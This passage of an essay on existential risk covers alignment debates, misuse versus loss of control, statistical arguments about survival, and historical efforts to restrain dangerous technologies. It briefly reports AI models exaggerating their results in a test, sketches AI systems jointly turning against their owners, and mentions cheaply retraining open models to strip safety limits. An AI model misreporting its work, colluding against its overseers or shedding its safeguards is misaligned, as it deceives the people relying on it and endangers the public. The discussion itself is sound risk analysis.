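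A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a dangerous technology does not need wide adoption to do harm. A hospital must train staff and satisfy regulators before it uses a new treatment, but a cult doesn't need anyone's approval to use a weapon. Slow adoption could also increase the danger. Most defences only work once many organizations have put them in place, so faster discovery would leave them further behind the threats.

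The bottleneck objection is therefore stronger against predictions of sudden abundance than against predictions of danger, though it is still good evidence that the acceleration will be uneven. Anyone who expects AI to find a recipe for ruin soon should be able to say what has kept people from finding it already. A recipe that only a brilliant chemist could work out from known theory might be found soon, but one that depended on years of observing living things would probably take much longer, even with ASI.

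### Power and control

Most public discussion of ASI has been about whether people could keep control of it. Nielsen thinks this is the wrong focus, because great power would be dangerous whoever held it. He concludes that much of AI safety researchers' work may be bringing catastrophe closer, though many of them reject this.

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their users or developers intend. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, soon began repeating racial slurs it had picked up from users. ChatGPT was far more polite, largely because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model favour the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and others had developed the method partly for safety reasons. According to Nielsen, it was crucial to ChatGPT's success, which set off a race to build stronger systems. He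 compares such techniques to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

Nielsen also argues that alignment will not last. Armies and criminals can use the same knowledge to build systems with different limits, or with none, and removing the limits from a model that anyone can download is cheap. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining such a model to give more help with dangerous biological questions. Nielsen concludes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

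Epoch AI's test gives some support to the first step of this argument. The models exaggerated their results, so researchers had to check everything. A model that reported its failures honestly would be safer and would also speed up AI research.

The argument is weaker as a reason to blame individual researchers. Nielsen says that companies will always pay for alignment because it makes their products better, so one more person working on it adds little safety. But if companies can easily replace that person, he or she also does little to speed up AI development. His premise gives safety researchers a good reason to look for neglected work elsewhere, such as on institutions and defences, but it doesn't suggest that those who stay are doing much harm.

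A more basic objection is that an uncontrolled AI system could be fatal without discovering anything. Suppose people come to rely on AI to run power stations, factories, transport and large numbers of robots. If those AI systems acted together against their owners, they could cut off people's food and electricity using existing equipment. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case of his own argument, with the ASI itself as a kind of recipe for ruin. That stretches the term, since a recipe for ruin is supposed to be cheap. He concedes that the first ASI would probably be extremely expensive, but expects cheaper ones to follow.

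Misuse and loss of control need different remedies. Governments could reduce misuse by restricting who may use a powerful system, but this would do nothing about a system that its own developers could not control. Nielsen may be right that existential risk does not require machines to escape control, but people still need to know whether machines could escape in order to choose the right remedies.

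Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, argued that if a single ASI ends up dominating the world, its goals will determine everything that happens, so people should work on alignment. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one part of making ASI safe, and that companies would do plenty of alignment work. He also thinks this work has probably brought such a system closer while making it less likely that only one will dominate. He admits that the question is very complicated.

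Aligned AI could also strengthen defence. It could find software flaws before attackers do, design vaccines, or refuse to develop a technology that institutions could not manage. An ASI might recognize such technologies early, since human scientists foresaw the nuclear chain reaction and the dangers of mirror life years before anyone could build a bomb or a mirror bacterium. Nielsen answers that other developers would build systems that did not refuse, and that defences spread only as fast as institutions adopt them.

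He compares making AI safe to making matches safe, since societies control fire mostly by changing everything around the match. He cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. The comparison supports his view that protection outside the system is slow and costly, but it also shows that such protection can work. AI could make parts of it cheaper, for example by designing better materials or detecting new diseases sooner.

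The two sides agree on some points. Nielsen's own version of the alignment problem includes preventing AI systems from going rogue. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect much slower change, also think that most protection against misuse has to come from outside the AI model. The remaining disagreement is largely about what would happen without alignment work. If companies would build equally powerful systems almost as soon without it, the work speeds them up only slightly and reduces one serious danger. If customers and governments would reject systems that behaved badly, the work may be what allows companies to keep racing to build more powerful ones.

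It also matters who makes a dangerous discovery first. The companies with the most computing power are likely to make it before a cult or criminal group. If their systems were aligned, and the companies warned governments, defenders would have some time to prepare before others made the same discovery.

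## What survival so far can show

AI may keep speeding up discovery for years before anyone learns whether the pessimists were right. Meanwhile, sceptics can point to humanity's survival so far. The weak-reassurance belief is that this survival is weak evidence about the future. Whether that is true depends mostly on how long people have lived with the hazard. They have faced asteroids and volcanoes for as long as they have existed, but nuclear weapons for only 81 years.

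### Natural hazards

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this figure to estimate an upper limit on the yearly chance that natural causes will wipe out humanity. Humanity's survival record reflects all natural hazards, including undiscovered ones that would be missed by adding up separate estimates for asteroids, eruptions and so on.

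If the chance of extinction is μ a year, the chance of lasting t years is about e<sup>−μt</sup>. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 it would have had one chance in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and counting from its origin lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000. These three limits correspond to extinction risks of about 0.7, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent a century.

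Other evidence fits the limits. By the highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, a typical mammal species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out in a given year. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth roughly once in six million years. Giant volcanic eruptions fit less easily, since by one estimate they happen every 17,000 years, almost as often as the loosest limit would allow extinction. But humanity survived the worst eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

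The limits apply only to hazards that have stayed the same or become less dangerous. Nearly all of the 200,000 years passed without nuclear weapons or genetic engineering, so they provide no evidence about the risk from either. They still provide some evidence about natural hazards that technology has made worse. A natural disease could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction this year only if modern conditions such as air travel had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the loosest limit allows.

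Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, though the evidence for this is much weaker. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If we simply assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, Kennedy's estimate implies that the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the loosest upper limit on natural risk. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds of war at one in 100, which on the same assumption makes the risk of extinction 1 in 100,000, within that limit.

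### Eighty-one years with nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By a rule the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised, if something has not happened in n trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is 1/(n + 2). After 81 years the rule gives 1 in 83, or about 1.2 per cent, for the coming year.

Much higher and much lower rates also fit the record. At a rate of 3.6 per cent a year, 81 quiet years in a row would occur about one time in twenty, so nobody can rule out rates up to that level by the usual 95 per cent standard.

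| Yearly chance of use in war | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1.2% | 38% | 70% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

The first and last rows imply very different futures for our grandchildren, and the record of survival so far is too short to show which is right.

Laplace's rule also makes an odd first estimate. With no record, it gives an even chance of nuclear war in the first year, or in the first month if one counts in months. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests adding a number to the denominator to make the first estimate reasonable. If the chance in the first year is taken to be about 1 in 50, the estimate for next year falls from 1.2 to about 0.75 per cent. So even after eight decades, the estimate depends a good deal on the initial assumption. The rule also treats the rate as constant, although arsenals,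 warning systems and treaties have all changed since 1945.

*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* emphasizes that uncertainty about the yearly rate of nuclear use also matters over a century. Laplace's rule, which lowers the estimated rate after each year without use, implies a 55 per cent chance of use within 100 years, while a fixed rate of 1.2 per cent implies a 70 per cent chance.

The research organization Rethink Priorities combined several kinds of estimate to put the chance of nuclear war at about 1.1 per cent a year, and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38 per cent. The first figure is close to Laplace's, but this is weak confirmation because forecasters know the same 81 years of history. Neither figure is a risk of extinction, since a war in which one country exploded a single nuclear weapon would count and might kill fewer people than a large conventional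 war.

Wars in general provide a longer record. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests whether the relative peace since 1945 shows that large wars have become less likely. About 62 per cent of simulations with an unchanging risk contained a period at least as long and peaceful, so the peace could be luck. The same model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. The risk may still have fallen, but a few decades of data could easily be too little to show it.

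Data on past wars can also produce figures that are far too reassuring. *Can a war cause human extinction?* uses war deaths to estimate the chance of extinction from war at about 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> a year, or one in 16 trillion. One commenter objected that someone who started from such a tiny number would need extremely strong evidence to change their mind. Only one war in history has involved nuclear weapons, so the data contain almost nothing about the kind of war that might cause extinction.

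### Near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so.

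The physicist Max Tegmark treats these episodes as signs of fragility. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), he writes that without such people "we might already have had a global nuclear war". He thinks such a war would most likely start by accident or misunderstanding.

A more reassuring interpretation is that the safeguards worked. Both governments relied on people as well as machines to judge whether an attack was real. If Petrov had reported the alarm as genuine, other officers and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide what to do.

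A near miss should raise our estimate of how often dangerous alarms happen and lower our estimate of how likely each one is to cause a war. Suppose there have been 20 serious alarms. If each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a war, the chance of getting through all 20 without one would have been only 12 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it would have been 98 per cent. So 20 alarms without a war favour the 0.1 per cent estimate over the 10 per cent estimate by about eight to one, though someone who had thought there were only two alarms might still end up more worried.

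Simply counting near misses adds little to counting years. Researchers have listed about 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 62 chance that the next incident will lead to one. At slightly less than one incident a year, that comes to 1.4 per cent a year. This is close to the earlier estimate because both calculations use the same fact, that no such war has happened.

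The details of each incident are more informative. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine group and happened to be aboard that vessel, which suggests luck. Petrov was doing his assigned job, which is better evidence of a working safeguard, although another officer might have trusted the computer. Both accounts also rely heavily on what people remembered decades later. The incidents are good evidence that nuclear war was possible on particular days, but nobody can say whether the chance was 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

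### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers give survival little weight for a more radical reason. Nobody could have observed anything else, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left no one to look at the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this observation selection effect makes deadly events look rarer than they are.

Imagine 2,000 planets like Earth, each with an even chance of a giant eruption in a given million years. Nine eruptions in ten kill all intelligent life. About 1,000 planets have no eruption, and of the other 1,000, about 100 survive one. Intelligent life then remains on 1,100 planets, and only 100 of them, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50 per cent, 5.5 times as high.

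Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of histories that nobody could observe. The deadlier an event is, the larger this range becomes. They conclude that estimates of an event's frequency based on the historical record deserve no confidence if the event would certainly wipe out humanity. Their main examples are asteroid impacts, giant eruptions, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, whose frequency scientists estimate largely from traces on Earth.

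The arithmetic is correct, but *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that it leaves out half of the evidence. The calculation shows what survivors would see given the true chance, but real people have to infer the chance from what they see, and their long survival is evidence that it is low.

Suppose people know of one eruption in the past eleven million years and are choosing between two theories. The dangerous theory puts the chance of an eruption at 50 per cent per million years, and the calm theory puts it at 1 in 11 per million years. Under both theories, nine in ten eruptions kill everyone. Among planets with survivors, a record of one eruption is about four times as common if the dangerous theory is true, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But if the dangerous theory is true, only 0.14 per cent of planets would have any survivors after eleven million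 years, compared with 39 per cent if the calm theory is true. Survival and the record of one eruption together favour the calm theory by about 72 to 1.

Somebody who tossed a coin eleven times and got one head would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by the same ratio. How deadly eruptions are makes no difference, because surviving the one that happened was equally unlikely on both theories.

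Thomas also imagines a Martian who has studied Earth's geology and whose survival never depended on Earth's volcanoes. The Martian could have found that an eruption had destroyed life on Earth, while a person on Earth could not. But both have the same geological record, and Thomas sees no reason for them to draw different conclusions from it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that if humans need a long time to develop science, any humans able to study the question will find a long history behind them, however high the extinction rate. They found that this selection effect usually changes the natural limits little. If science develops by chance, and species like ours typically last only 1,000 years, the few that develop it will do so early and have a short history behind them. In that model, selection raises the loosest limit by a factor of only about 1.2.

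The bias becomes severe only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread elsewhere. Thomas thinks the original limits hold even then, because surviving long enough to develop science is also evidence of a low extinction rate.

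Toby Crisford had made a similar argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, and most later replies have been about what remains of the effect. In an online discussion started by Eli Rose (2024), Lukas Finnveden compared two rival principles for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from a group of observers, called a reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they should favour theories on which more observers exist. In Finnveden's example with two planets, people are initially 50 per cent confident that conditions are dangerous. After surviving one period, they lower this to 38.5 per cent under the first principle and 35.7 per cent under the second.

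Survival is therefore reassuring on both principles. Trammell replied that the small gap comes from a separate puzzle about how many people will ever live, and Finnveden found this convincing. They agreed that a real shadow would probably appear if people compared themselves only with observers at the same stage of history, but Trammell did not think anyone had argued for doing so. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference if the class is large enough (*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, 2026), which counts against using such a narrow class.

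The shadow is mainly an argument about natural hazards, but *A Pin and a Balloon* applies it to human activity. If people have survived by luck, some natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small disturbance from industry could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. Runaway global warming is the main example. The argument depends on the shadow being real, so it is much weaker if Thomas is right. Climate scientists can also study how close the Earth is to runaway warming without relying on the length of human history.

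### Disasters that leave survivors

Even if Thomas is wrong, the shadow has little effect on estimates for most of the disasters people worry about. In the formula that Ćirković and colleagues use, an event that humanity would certainly survive produces no bias. If humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, people will underestimate the event's frequency by a factor of at most 1.11.

Extinction is very hard to bring about. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. An event at Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of the population, would leave nearly seven billion people to record it. If a nuclear war had killed a tenth of humanity in 1983, people today would know. The absence of such a war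 is therefore ordinary evidence about how likely such wars are, though it is weak because the record is short.

### The silence of the sky

If anyone could find other civilizations, they would provide a longer record than humanity's own. The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where all the other civilizations were. Carl Sagan considered self-destruction as a possible answer.

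In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) turned the puzzle into an argument about humanity's prospects. Hanson lists nine steps from lifeless matter to a civilization that spreads visibly across the stars, including the first simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction and animals that use tools. Humanity is at the eighth step. Since nobody seems to have completed the ninth, at least one of the steps must be extremely unlikely, and Hanson calls it the Great Filter. Humanity may have already passed the filter through great luck, or may still have to face it, in which case the future is bleak. Hanson therefore thinks that finding life elsewhere would probably be bad news, since it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

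Life on Earth began fairly soon after the planet cooled, but this does not show that life is common. Hanson illustrates why with the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. They will almost always fail. In the rare cases when they succeed, the last two locks take about a quarter of an hour each, although one is ten times harder than the other, because anybody who spent longer on either ran out of time. Brewer and colleagues also conclude that this early start is compatible with life being very rare.

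Selection effects matter here even if there is no anthropic shadow. Trammell explains that Earth's long history is good evidence that Earth is hospitable, but it would be a mistake to infer that other planets are too. However rare life is, anyone who asks about it will be on a planet where it began.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that our failure to see alien civilizations was never much of a puzzle. Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins. Most use a single best guess for each factor, as if they knew it exactly.

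Sandberg, Drexler and Ord illustrate the mistake with nine factors multiplied together, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor equals its average of 0.1, each star has a one in a billion chance of producing a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is less than 10<sup>−43</sup>. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

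The real uncertainty is much greater, since nobody knows how life begins. Using their own ranges for the factors, Sandberg and colleagues get an average of 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32. Before accounting for the failure to detect any other civilization, they put the chance that humanity is alone at 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Accounting for it raises the chance to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe, depending on which observations one uses.

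The silence from other civilizations is then weak evidence about humanity's future. When Sandberg and colleagues add it to their model, their median estimate for the share of planets with life falls by a factor of at least seven and possibly 10<sup>37</sup>. Their median for how long civilizations last falls by at most about half. The share of planets with life changes most because it was the most uncertain factor in the model, and it concerns a step that Earth passed in the distant past.

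This conclusion depends on their judgement about how uncertain the origin of life is. They note that the conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than a factor of about ten million. Finding life on Mars that had begun independently would narrow it a great deal, and Hanson's warning would then be much more serious.

Self-destruction is also a poor explanation for the silence because it would have to happen almost without exception, as in Sotos's model. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) includes the widespread use of AI and robotics among the possible filters. But machines that outlived their makers might spread through space, so AI could explain the silence only if it destroyed civilizations without replacing them. Civilizations might also survive and stay small.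 *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that civilizations cannot sustain exponential growth, which would keep them from spreading across the galaxy.

One argument puts the filter in the future whatever biologists discover. According to *SIA doomsday*, the self-indication assumption favours theories on which many civilizations reach our stage, and if many reach it and none spreads, the obstacle must come afterwards. The reasoning is valid, but the assumption is doubtful. Brewer and colleagues explain that people who rely on the assumption alone strongly prefer any theory that gives the universe a huge population, just because it offers more chances for them to exist.

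### How long a record would have to be

The belief that survival so far is only weak reassurance is wrong about natural hazards and mostly right about new technology, though selection effects have little to do with it. Ruling out a risk above 0.1 per cent a year with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, far longer than any modern weapon has existed. Five years of survival with a new technology cannot rule out even a 45 per cent annual risk at that level of confidence, and a technology that nobody has invented has no record at all.

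Sceptics can make better use of the past by counting technologies instead of years. Suppose people have developed 1,000 important technologies and none has devastated civilization. The chance that any given technology would do so is then probably below 0.3 per cent. This is evidence that devastating technologies are uncommon, but there could still be several in the next thousand. The estimate also assumes that future inventions will resemble past ones, which is the point in dispute, since wider access and AI may change what people can discover and who can use it.

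People can learn more from past survival when they know what caused it. Von Neumann thought people had come through earlier dangers by adapting. If he was right, the way to judge the next danger is by how well governments and scientists have controlled the last few.

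## Whether dangerous technology can be held back or made safe in time

Governments and scientists have tried several times to hold back a dangerous technology, with very mixed results. The no-brakes belief is that nobody can rely on such efforts. Its most extreme form is technological determinism, the view that people will eventually invent everything they can, so restraint can only delay an invention.

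### Whether people will invent everything they can

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives a careful version of this view, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could provide. He reasons that there is usually more than one route to a capability. If nobody funds the direct route, people may get there indirectly, or better instruments and theories may one day make the direct route take very little effort.

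The early history of the atomic bomb fits the conjecture. The United States kept its designs secret, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima. Spies helped, but Bostrom cites a historian's judgement that without them Soviet physicists would have needed only another year or two.

The conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Nielsen thinks people will invent only a tiny fraction of possible technologies, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. For example, proteins are chains of amino acids, of which living things mostly use 20 kinds, so there are 20<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>130</sup>, possible proteins 100 links long. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup>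 atoms, so people could never make more than a tiny fraction of these proteins.

Bostrom is writing about capabilities and Nielsen about particular technologies, so both could be right. Many different proteins might dissolve a blood clot, and a drug company needs only one of them. If thousands of different designs could destroy civilization, somebody would probably come across one while looking for something else, but if only one intricate design would work, people might never find it unless they were looking for it.

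The conjecture also includes no date, so a delay of fifty years would be consistent with it, and could save civilization if a defence were developed in the meantime. It therefore matters in practice how long people have managed to hold technologies back, and why they held some back longer than others.

### The record of restraint

| Case | What people tried to prevent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
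| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms | Scientists stopped for several months, then resumed under safety rules |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | Nine countries have them |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Developing and stockpiling biological weapons | The Soviet Union secretly broke it from the start |
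| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production of CFCs and similar chemicals | Production has nearly ended |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Pregnancies using edited embryos | One scientist is known to have gone ahead, in 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | The creation of a living mirror cell | Nobody can make one yet |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They feared the work might produce bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued similar rules in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did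 not appear.

The pause was in some ways easy to keep because only a few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and they expected to start again soon. The Asilomar organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting is a precedent for preventing accidents among well-meaning researchers but not deliberate misuse.

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting. By then the Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate it, was secretly expanding its own biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used the techniques that the scientists at Asilomar had wanted to make safe. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility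 only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest case for the belief that dangerous technology cannot be held back. It gave nobody the power to carry out routine inspections, and a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from outside. But the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention, partly because its nuclear weapons already deterred attack. States can give up a weapon when they see little use for it, even if they do not trust their rivals to do the same.

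Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and several countries that could have built their own relied on American protection instead. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006.

Control of materials contributed more to this success than secrecy did. Nielsen recounts that in the 1970s Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb could be very simple. Taylor's published remarks prompted at least two people outside the weapons programme to work out plausible designs. They could not have built a bomb without fissile material, which governments guard fairly well.

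Governments have been much worse at giving up nuclear weapons they already have. The number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 and is now about 12,000, still enough to destroy every large city. Bostrom points out that all sides accepted the danger during the Cold War, and that getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Governments still failed to agree to do it, so he doubts they would agree quickly about a newer danger that was easier to deny.

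The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because Du Pont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had something to gain. The company had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and, after some hesitation, supported the phase-out. Nielsen wonders whether every member of the United Nations would have ratified the treaty if Du Pont had fought it. Cheating was also easy to detect, because scientists could measure CFCs in the air without inspecting factories. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

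Restraint on heritable gene editing, which makes changes that descendants can inherit, rests more on professional disapproval. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before the method was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A third child was born from He's work, but nobody else is publicly known to have repeated the experiment. However, demand has also been weak, because parents can already avoid most inherited diseases by having embryos tested and choosing a healthy one. By late 2025 at least two American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, so the norm may soon be harder to maintain.

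Scientists are trying to stop mirror bacteria before anyone can make them. In February 2025, fifty years after the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, many participants at a new meeting there supported a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research showed that it would not be severely dangerous. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium the same year. Scientists have given up little so far, because chemists can pursue many of the benefits with mirror molecules alone. Researchers disagree about where to stop, because a mirror ribosome could help them manufacture drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The agreement will be stronger evidence that dangerous technology can be held back if it lasts after the remaining steps become cheap.

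These six cases are famous, and researchers may have abandoned other dangerous work without leaving much of a record. In the successful cases, people had a substitute, could detect cheating, could control a scarce material, or had little to gain by going ahead. Only the last of these would apply to a cheap weapon that one person could make at home from ordinary materials, and it would not deter the apocalyptic residual, who would not care about gain.

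Restraint also did not have to be perfect in these cases. Humanity survived the Soviet programme, and He's experiment affected three children. With a recipe for ruin, restraint would have to hold without a single exception. The record therefore shows that restraint can work, but it offers little reassurance about the technologies that worry Nielsen most.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Several companies are racing to develop AI, which is already very profitable. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining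 to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and other projects.

In September, Amodei had called for slower AI development, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him describing six weeks as "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says that no security or safety incident prompted the pause.

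A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over its rivals while hardly slowing the industry, because the rivals keep working. Anthropic also continued its smaller experiments, so it may recover some of the lost time.

If every leading company had stopped together, as Berg and other biologists did in 1974, the industry might have slowed by about six weeks. But the companies were competing for billions of dollars in sales, which the biologists were not. Chinese companies would also have had to agree, since Amodei estimates that they are only 6 to 12 months behind.

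Moving Anthropic's researchers to safety work may matter more than the delay itself. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post stresses that the delay was only one of several costly steps, including this move. In Gan's models, such a shift could reduce the risk considerably if safety research is productive enough.

### Safety that the market supplies

People have usually dealt with dangerous technologies by making them safer after adopting them, often successfully. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that the yearly murder rate in England fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century. Over the same period, ordinary people gained access to guns, cars and explosives. Nielsen imagines how surprised Genghis Khan would be at how peacefully people now live together.

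Nielsen compares the growth of cooperation behind this decline to the stage in evolution when single cells stopped competing and joined into bodies. If the trend continued, people or machines with enormous power might not want to hurt one another. But cells still turn cancerous, and a single one can kill the body.

Flying is an even clearer success. According to Nielsen, deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, or roughly 7.5 per cent a year on average. He once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what one change he would make if he could make any. The man said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. When safety experts have only such small improvements left to wish for, their industry has already done most of what it can.

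Nielsen calls this "market-supplied safety". A crash is immediate and public, and it kills customers, so airlines and aircraft makers lose a lot of money when they are careless. Boeing lost billions of dollars after two crashes of its 737 MAX, which he takes as a sign that the incentives work. He probably gives the market too much credit. Governments investigate crashes, license pilots and can ground an aircraft, and companies might have learned more slowly without this oversight. The industry also learned from accidents that killed hundreds of people at a time, and nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe that way.

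Markets supply much less safety when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or when it falls on people who took no part in the sale. For example, a landlord who leaves out fire doors saves money, while the tenants and neighbours bear much of the risk. People therefore control fire largely through building codes, inspections and public fire brigades. Americans spent about 1.5 per cent of GDP on fire protection in 2014. Many people dislike the rules, and cities often adopted them only after a disaster. London began to require brick or stone houses after the Great Fire of 1666 destroyed most of the old city.

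Nielsen expects markets to handle many of the dangers of ASI badly. Companies have good reason to stop a chatbot from insulting its users, but less reason to prevent harm that appears years later through another company's model built with the same know-how. A company that uses AI to design medicines will take credit for a cure, but he doubts it would accept responsibility if someone else used similar methods to design a poison.

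Economists' standard remedy for an activity that harms others is to tax it by the amount of damage it does. Nielsen thinks such a tax on dangerous AI is worth exploring but would be very hard to set. Even for carbon dioxide, whose effects scientists have studied for decades, the US government's estimate of the damage per tonne was roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. An AI system may look harmless when a company sells it and turn out to be dangerous later. If it could wipe out humanity, the correct tax would be practically unlimited. A tax would work better for smaller harms that people can measure, such as security flaws.

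Societies could protect themselves from disease as they have from fire. Nielsen credits the researcher Carl Shulman with observing that high-containment laboratory space costs only a few times as much as ordinary property in San Francisco, with both on the order of $1,000 a square foot. The comparison suggests that rich societies could afford to make all their buildings much safer against airborne disease. Nielsen thinks they might do so if biological disasters became common or severe enough, but that would be too late if the first such disaster killed most people.

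### Speeding up protective technology

The policy of differential technology development is to build such defences before people need them. Bostrom notes that this makes sense even if all inventions are inevitable, because their order can still matter. He would discourage cheaper ways of enriching uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier access to bombs. He would speed up systems that detect disease outbreaks or secret weapons programmes.

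Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. His examples include better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Buterin distrusts plans that rely on one authority to decide which technologies are good, so he favours defences that individuals and small communities can use themselves. However, in a January 2025 follow-up he described an emergency measure that would cut the world's supply of computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He would turn to it if making companies liable for damage was not enough.

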